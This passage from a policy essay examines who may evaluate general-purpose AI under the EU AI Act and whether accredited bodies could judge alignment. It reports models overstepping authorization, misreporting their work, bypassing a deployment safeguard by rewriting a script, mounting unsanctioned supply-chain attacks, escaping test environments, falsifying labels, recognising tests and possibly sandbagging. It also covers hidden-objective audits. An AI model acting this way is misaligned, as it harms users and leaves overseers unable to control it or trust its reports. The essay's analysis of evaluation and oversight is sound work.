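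The Code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation team members: a relevant PhD, recognized publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. In a new field, the Code accepts equivalent study or experience in a neighboring one. These are only indications, so the Code doesn't automatically exclude someone who has spent 18 months finding serious faults in language models, whereas the medical-device rules would.

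| | Notified body under Article 31 | Outside evaluator under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is qualified? | A national authority, before it starts work | The developer that hires it |
| Who can challenge that decision? | Other member states and the Commission | The AI Office |
| Accreditation | Optional, but common | None |
| Consultancy for developers | Not if it might conflict with independent judgment | No express ban |
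| Place of establishment | An EU country | Anywhere |

The AI Office checks a developer's choice of evaluator only after the developer has made it. The developer must explain the choice in its Model Report, with reference to the qualification criteria. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies an interim version. The interim version must explain how outside evaluators' input affected the decision to release, but it doesn't have to explain why the developer chose them. The AI Office could therefore learn that an evaluator had little relevant experience when people have already been using the model for three weeks.

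Under the Code, an independent evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The evaluator can still have a contract with the developer, because the definition mentions contractual safeguards. A firm that earns 70% of its revenue from one developer is plainly dependent on it, and one that earns 2% probably isn't, but the Code sets no threshold between them. It also doesn't require a waiting period for people who have just left the developer, or expressly prevent an evaluator from first helping the developer design its internal tests. The evaluator's own conflict-of-interest policy has to cover these cases.

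### What evaluators can see, and what happens to their findings

Evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access, which may be much more than a customer gets. Where appropriate, it includes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, the raw scores behind its choice of words, and its chain of thought (the text in which some models reason before they answer). It can also include a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who tests only the public version might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

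This is a better starting point than that of a notified body, which can get access to a model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means. But the Code lets the developer judge what access is adequate, and an evaluator who wants more can complain but has no formal way to require it. Even complaining may be risky for a small firm that hopes to work with the developer again.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. A team that can reuse its existing tests could do a lot in that time, but one that first has to build a simulated company in which the model could try to avoid being shut down may spend most of it fixing bugs. Evaluators must also get enough computing power to repeat their tests, along with information such as earlier results and relevant training data.

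A developer may not store or analyze the questions and answers from an outside evaluation without the evaluator's permission. Without this rule, the developer could train its next model to pass those tests, and a good result would be little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

The evaluator may write a report but does not issue a certificate. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced that decision, and attach any available reports as far as confidentiality allows. A notified body that finds a serious fault can refuse the certificate and keep the product off the market, while an evaluator under the Code can only warn. If the developer doesn't act on the warning, the AI Office has to.

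The AI Office's ability to do that depends on what it receives. Model Reports must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model behaved deceptively in 2% of test runs, five random samples would have about a 10% chance of including at least one deceptive run. The office would need 35 samples for a 50% chance. The developer must add any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but it decides which ones do. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so routinely for evaluations of loss of control.

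Outsiders get another chance to evaluate the model once it is on sale. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Other researchers can then check the published work, which they can hardly ever do with a notified body's assessment, but the model is already in use by then.

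### The AI Office can test models itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself instead of relying on developers and their evaluators. The office can do this if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It can also investigate systemic risks this way, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. It must first consult the board of member state representatives.

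The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. The Act requires them to have expertise in AI, to be independent of every AI provider, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 2026, adds detailed rules, but most of them concern independence, secrecy and access.

Experts must declare their interests. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources when it judges an expert's independence, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has done evaluations for the Commission before. These are factors to weigh, so a contract with a developer six months earlier doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule would shrink an already small pool of testers.

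The regulation has much less on competence, with no minimum experience, list of qualifications or accreditation. The Commission sets its selection criteria in each call for applications and can keep a standing list of the people it selects. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through ordinary procurement. These rules allow a practical test of skill but don't require one.

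A developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto, whereas a notified body needs the provider's agreement to use a subcontractor. The Commission can end an expert's appointment on three grounds: serious doubts about the expert's independence, failure to protect secrets, and clear proof from the developer that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. Poor work isn't a separate ground, although the Commission could presumably deal with that in the expert's contract.

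The rules on access are the strongest in this field. The Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code, and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer doesn't learn which tests the experts ran. The developer must also remove technical obstacles that would seriously hinder the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

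So the law allows the AI Office to repeat an outside evaluator's technical work, which notifying authorities rarely do for the notified bodies they oversee. If an evaluator reports that a model almost never resists shutdown, the office can run its own tests on the same model. Whether it does depends mainly on its staff.

### The first months of enforcement

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, like those at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recruited specialists from the large developers.

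By a rough calculation, the unit's 36 people could probably do a few thorough evaluations a year, but not one for every important release. If five testers spent 20 business days on each of the four listed risks, evaluating one model would take 400 person-days. The whole unit has about 7,900 person-days a year, at 220 working days per person, so ten models would use up about half of them. Some of the staff must also read reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases.

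The number of models could also grow. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed the rules.

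The unit can call on the scientific panel, whose 60 members had first met by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

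The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while a legal analysis on Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". They were binding despite that title, since developers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring one or giving misleading answers.

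One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 links the figure of 30 to safety measures, but Mondaq's account is more detailed, and the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 companies makes it more plausible.

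The developers had replied by early November, and the AI Office was analyzing their answers, according to ECO. By then the office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible.

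The Commission learned of some incidents from journalists, which is worrying because most of this system depends on what developers disclose. The explanation may be innocent, since Virkkunen added that companies don't always know what their own AI agents are doing, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. But an office judging the quality of an outside evaluation also depends on the developer for the evaluator's report, the reasons for choosing that evaluator and the sample results.

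The AI Office seems to recognize that the qualification rules need more detail. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", which usually means that evaluators work inside a developer instead of testing its finished model from outside. These workshops could lead to guidance that developers would find hard to ignore, although workshops don't create binding requirements.

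### Should developers choose their own evaluators?

The best argument for the current arrangement is that very few people can do this work, and a stricter system might exclude many of them. Article 31's rules on establishment and consultancy could rule out American testing groups and firms that also advise developers. The Code allows developers to hire both without delay.

Accreditation also works best when assessors agree on what counts as good work. An accreditation body can watch an auditor conduct an interview and judge it against decades of practice. Accreditors have no comparable experience to help them decide whether a simulated shutdown is realistic enough to show how a model would behave in a real one. If they wrote detailed criteria now, they might reward evaluators for using methods that will be out of date in a year.

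The AI Office is better placed to supervise these choices than 27 national authorities would be. It sees every signatory's Model Report, so it can notice that one developer gave its evaluators five weeks and full access while another gave them ten days and a customer account. Developers also can't look for a more lenient supervisor in another country.

The argument against this arrangement is that the developer chooses its own evaluator. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside evaluation is valuable largely because internal reviews suffer from conflicts of interest. Evaluators who hope for another contract have a conflict too. So do notified bodies, but a national authority has already judged them competent and can withdraw their designation. The Code has no list of evaluators from which a careless one could be removed. The AI Office can object to one developer's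 choice, but the same evaluator can still work for another.

The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator makes this worse. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to set its requirements so high that nobody meets them. It has to show that it searched, but a public call offering modest pay and a short deadline for the work might also attract no suitable applicants. The AI Office would have to decide after the release whether the search was serious.

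The exception was probably necessary to get any requirement adopted. The European think tank interface described mandatory outside assessment before release as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the Code, and reported growing opposition from industry. It argued for the requirement partly by comparison with products such as syringes and boilers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but PIP's breast implants also had a formally designated outside assessor for more than twelve years.

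On balance, it was reasonable to leave accreditation out of the Code in 2025, but developers should not have been allowed to decide who is qualified without any check in advance. A modest change would fix much of this. Developers would tell the AI Office whom they intend to hire before the evaluation starts, and the office would have, say, ten business days to object. A developer would also have to ask the office for names before using the exception for failing to find a qualified evaluator. The Commission can already keep a standing list of experts for its own evaluations, which could be a starting point for those names.

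The AI Office could also test evaluators with planted faults, as a national authority could test would-be notified bodies. The Code's list of evaluation methods already includes "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. The office could give a candidate several models, including one trained to mislead users about refunds, and see whether the candidate finds it. An evaluator might pass and still miss a fault that nobody planted, since such faults may be subtler. But if a candidate failed, the office would learn within a few days that they weren't ready, before anyone relied on them to evaluate a real model.

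## Could an accredited body judge a model's alignment?

Developers already judge their own models' alignment when they decide what to release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October, but on 28 September 2026 it said it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without first asking permission.

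Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. It had improved at persisting when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two findings may be connected, since a model that keeps trying is more likely to try to get around a block. Jain said safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, so this was partly a decision about how much overstepping to accept in return for persistence.

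OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and made the decision. Holding back a product costs money, so outsiders have little reason to suspect that OpenAI was too strict with itself. A decision to release is harder to take on trust, and OpenAI made one seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

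One of the two things that counted against GPT-6.1 was how it reported on its own work. This problem may be much smaller in GPT-6.2, but to check that, an outside body would need both models' results on the same tests, the standard OpenAI applied, the test tasks, the rules for deciding whether an action was authorized, and complete logs. A body that only wanted to form its own opinion could write its own tests and set its own standard, but it would still need access to the model before release and enough time to test it.

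### The law covers systems in defined uses

A notified body assesses a high-risk AI system for its intended purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose model that OpenAI meant to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Ordinary programming isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so no notified body would have had a role in the decision.

The Commission can change part of this without a new law. Article 7 lets it add uses to the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 43 lets it move listed uses from self-assessment to notified bodies. Suppose electricity companies start using AI agents that change settings in the grid. The list already includes critical infrastructure, but only its safety components. The Commission could add these agents and then require outside assessment for them. A notified body would have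 to establish, among other things, whether the agent changes settings that nobody authorized it to change, which is close to the question OpenAI asked about GPT-6.1.

The Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight areas already there and is at least as risky as the uses listed. An office assistant that reads confidential email would probably not qualify, however often it overstepped. The Commission must also consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments, and at present they have little or none. Neither article lets the Commission send general-purpose models to notified bodies, because those models have their own chapter of the Act, which contains no conformity assessment. Sending them to notified bodies would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

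So the legal obstacle applies to the model but not to every system built on it. The grid agent would also be easier to assess than the model, because the electricity company can list the settings the agent may change.

### Nobody has written down what "aligned" requires

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. An assessor can't check that against a standard, because no standard defines "aligned". Narrower requirements are more promising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that a standard could borrow, and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

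| What the test counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| After a second model blocked an action, retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits server during an extremely hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work, such as an unauthorized payment, despite instructions on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% |

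GPT-6 Astra would have failed the second test under a standard that set a 5% limit for each. OpenAI released it anyway, and pointed out that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards, which would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts, were off during the test. That is a reasonable defense, but it shows how much the result depends on who sets the limit.

Even a narrow requirement needs detailed rules for grading. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard only allowed deployment from the main version of the code, so the model rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception. OpenAI's monitor classified this as serious misbehavior. Until the standard specifies whose permission counts, one competent grader could excuse the model because the user had asked for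 exactly this, while another could fault it because the user had no right to switch off a safeguard that protected the whole company.

The choice of scenario matters even more. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it on difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model could reach. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it created fake identities and made useful contributions to other people's software to gain their trust, so that they would later accept malicious code.

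AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test with the off-limits server had the opposite result, with no attacks by GPT-6 Astra and a great many by its predecessor. Both results may be correct. Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and a tempting shortcut, but OpenAI's had two planted targets inside the exercise, while AISI's simulated the open internet. An assessor who ran only one test would have reached the wrong conclusion about which model stays within its authorization in general.

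When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500. A standard could therefore require companies to state the limits of every task. That would help, but users often give vague instructions, and a model that follows only explicit limits is less trustworthy than one that can infer them. A good standard would require tests with both explicit and vague instructions, with the results reported separately. It would also have to define what counts as permission. GPT-6 Astra asked before acting in 81% of cases but sometimes went ahead when the only reply was an automated message. In some of these cases, its reasoning identified the message as automated.

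With requirements of this kind, an accredited body could assess part of a model's alignment. The requirements would need regular additions, because a model can meet all of them and still misbehave in a way that nobody has listed yet.

### Models can recognize tests

A test result is useful to a customer only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. This was already uncertain because test questions differ from real ones, and it is more uncertain now that models often detect a test and may change their behavior in response.

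Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one simulation, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

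In 41% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included a remark that this might be a test, and the share was 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An accredited body would need the same freedom to call a result inconclusive, but doing so will be harder for a certifier whose client expects a yes or a no than it was for Apollo.

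Models don't necessarily behave better when they recognize a test. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but AISI couldn't tell how far this influenced the attacks. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, the 12% overstates the danger. But models can be wrong about this, as in Anthropic's incidents of July 2026, when they mistook real companies' computers for part of an exercise. So an assessor can't dismiss bad behavior, or fully trust good behavior, from a model that thought it was in a test.

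OpenAI's best answer to this problem is to build tests from real work. It took 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there while another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded the continuations and found serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

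OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by asking a model to pick the genuine continuation from a pair. The model chose GPT-6 Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two had been indistinguishable. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which GPT-6 Astra or its predecessor showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

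This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own programming work. It is weaker evidence about how the models behave for customers, whose work may differ. It also detects only the awareness that a model writes down, and GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Transformer, OpenAI conceded that it would probably not notice if the model deliberately and covertly underperformed.

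OpenAI found even more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in an earlier version. Thezvi infers that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. Two versions are too few to establish that, but the increase makes test results less reliable evidence for assessors.

It would be better to treat test results as a forecast and check them against actual use. OpenAI's simulation implies about 630 serious flags per million tasks. The company says it monitors all outside use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools, so an accredited body could take a random sample of those records after a month and count the serious flags. If it found a rate of 3,000 per million, it could suspend the certificate, whether the cause was test awareness, different users or a mistake in the simulation. Customers' privacy would make this difficult, but automated monitors could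 do most of the reading.

Checks on real use rely on the same kind of monitor as the tests, so a model that deceives the monitor before release may also deceive it afterwards. They also come too late to prevent rare, disastrous actions. For those, the assessor needs some way to find out why a model behaves well. Finding this out depends on the assessor's skill and access.

### Assessors lack the skills and the access

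Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken et al., 2025) reports the clearest experiment on access. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and some of its scores are mistaken. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for instance that the reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and described them in documents that they used as training data. They then trained the language model to exploit most of these mistakes. It began to exploit the rest as well, which suggested that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a set of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this goal when asked.

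Four teams knew that something was wrong with the model and had three days to find out what. Three of them had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They searched the training data, studied the model's internal computations and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not find the goal.

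That is only one team with restricted access, so its failure could also be due to bad luck or differences in skill. The experiment was also easier than a real assessment in one important way, because the researchers had planted the goal with documents that a search could find. A goal that a model picks up by accident may leave no such trail. Still, the result is what one would expect, since talking to a model is a poor way to find something it has learned to hide in conversation.

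Neither notified bodies nor evaluators under the Code of Practice can count on the access that the three successful teams had. Limited access hampered even a specialist, Apollo, in its work on GPT-6 Astra. Apollo could read the model's reasoning for only two of its three days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

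A model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful to assessors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks where it must give a number immediately, so assessors who rely on written reasoning will have less to read. OpenAI concluded that auditors need additional techniques, and is investigating methods that examine the model's internal activity.

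Rules and contracts could remove this obstacle. A certification scheme could make access to the parameters and training data a condition of applying. Developers have legitimate worries about theft, but an assessor can work on the developer's premises or on computers the developer controls, as long as the developer can't see which tests the assessor runs.

Skill is scarcer, and contracts can't create it. The people who know how to investigate a model's internals mostly work for developers or a few research groups, and the criteria for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't require this ability. But the Anthropic experiment also suggests a way to test for it. An accreditation body could give applicants several models, some with planted goals and some without, and count how many goals they find and how often they raise a false alarm. It would need new models for each round because applicants would tell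 others what they had found. This would be a much better basis for accreditation than years of experience, although an applicant who finds planted goals might still miss ones that arise naturally.

### Four forms of accreditation

Besides notified bodies and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, accreditation bodies can accredit assessors under four other international standards that could apply to AI. Each standard leads to a different kind of statement. The payroll agent and "scheme X" in this table are invented, but the numbers come from the tests of GPT-6 Astra.

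| Standard | Whom it covers | A sentence it could support |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | "With internet access explicitly ruled out, the model attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 simulated runs." |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | "In our inspectors' judgment, this agent's restrictions are adequate for maintaining this company's payroll software." |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | "This version of the agent meets scheme X's limits on unauthorized actions." |
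| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that verify or validate claims | "The developer's statement that its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks is accurate." |

**ISO/IEC 17025** would suit an organization like AISI or Apollo best. Under it, a laboratory must show that its method measures what it is meant to, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and compare them with other laboratories' results where it can. Laboratories that test the security of IT products are already accredited to this standard, so it isn't limited to chemistry and machines.

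A laboratory that declares a pass or fail must also state its decision rule, which is how it accounts for uncertainty. Suppose the limit is attacks in 1% of simulations. Two attacks in 500 simulations is a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval that goes up to 1.4%. If the rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit, the model hasn't passed yet. Eight attacks in 2,000 simulations is the same rate, but the interval would go up to only about 0.8%, so the model would pass.

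The requirement for a valid method is harder to meet. The laboratory could easily prove that it counted attacks correctly in its simulation. But to prove that the simulation measures a tendency to overstep, it would have to show that models that do badly in the simulation also behave worse in real use. Until that evidence exists, an honest laboratory would seek accreditation only for measuring behaviour in the simulation.

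**ISO/IEC 17020** is the only one of these standards built around professional judgment. An inspector may check an object against detailed requirements, or use experience to judge it against general ones such as "safe to use". This makes inspection attractive for AI, because a requirement like "the agent respects the user's intentions" will always be general. An inspector could read the training data, study the model, test it in the company's payroll system, and weigh all of this without a fixed threshold.

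Professional judgment is limited by the profession's experience, and nobody has long experience of how agents fail. Two careful experts could therefore disagree about the same model. An accreditation body could measure how often this happens by having several inspectors judge the same models independently. If they mostly disagreed, their judgments would be of little use, however well documented.

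Accreditation for inspection also doesn't guarantee independence. The 2012 edition of the standard has a category for departments that inspect only for their own company, so in principle the OpenAI team that rejected GPT-6.1 could apply for accreditation.

A certifier working under **ISO/IEC 17065** would issue the kind of certificate that most buyers have in mind. Europe's accreditation bodies prefer this standard for notified bodies under the AI Act. It lets a certifier combine laboratory tests with inspections and audits, and keep checking the product after it goes on sale. But the certifier needs a scheme, a document that sets out the requirements and how to assess them, and no established scheme has requirements for an agent's unauthorized actions.

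The speed of assessment is another problem. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, while notified bodies usually need more than a year to assess a medical device. A certifier could assess the first version thoroughly and then test each update only for differences, but that would be risky where a small change in training can alter behavior, as OpenAI apparently found with GPT-6.1.

**ISO/IEC 17029** could be used soonest, because the developer supplies the claim and the verifier doesn't need a pass mark. A verifier would have to reject OpenAI's claim about the world's most aligned model as too vague, and ask which models OpenAI had compared and on what tests. But it could verify the count of 34 serious flags by rerunning the monitor on the stored records, grading a sample by hand, and checking whether OpenAI had left out any tasks.

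This standard also covers validation of claims about the future. OpenAI uses its simulation to forecast how often GPT-6 Astra will misbehave in its employees' programming work. A validator could examine the forecast's assumptions, such as whether the old tasks resemble new ones, and conclude that it is plausible. Assessors already do this for projects meant to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Validation is the closest any of the four comes to a statement about how a model will behave, but calling a forecast plausible is a weak claim, and it would apply only to the use the forecast covers.

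For now, the most useful combination would probably be an accredited laboratory that runs its own tests and a verifier that checks the developer's published figures. Both can do their work honestly without claiming to know whether the model is aligned. Inspection could become the best option later, if tests with planted faults and comparisons between inspectors show that inspectors' judgment is reliable.

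### Standards and laws in preparation

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards for testing AI. The part on the general approach, published in 2025, adapts established software testing methods to AI. Other parts cover red teaming (adversarial testing) and the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. These could give laboratories common methods, so that two laboratories testing the same model could get comparable results. But somebody would still have to decide how many unauthorized actions are too many.

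Another project, ISO/IEC 42007, is meant to guide people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. It could help them choose between testing, inspection and certification, and specify what an assessor should do when a model changes. Like the AI Act, it concerns systems, so people designing a scheme for models would have to adapt it.

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for audits of frontier developers fits this problem better in some ways, because their auditors would examine models as well as systems. A judgment on GPT-6.1 would have needed at least their second level of assurance, which takes months, but OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks of finding the problem. Auditors could finish in time only if they were already working with the developer during training, and working more closely with its staff would make it harder to stay independent.

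Two California bills take very different approaches to auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. The attorney general would consider an applicant's plan for assessing risks, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. Developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, so they would have strong reasons to seek certification and to prefer an organization that grants it easily.

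The same year's version of AB 1405 is much more modest. It would require anyone who audits AI under state law to enroll with a state agency, which would publish a list of those enrolled and let people report misconduct. Enrollment would not show that an auditor can find a hidden goal in a model, or even that anyone had tested this. But a public record of complaints would be useful because clients can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, and the Code of Practice has nothing like it.

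Courts could create demand for outside judgments before any of these rules are ready. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. A judge who agreed would have to specify who may verify a model and which claim they should check. If the order required only "verification", OpenAI could comply by having an outside body confirm that it had counted its own test results correctly.
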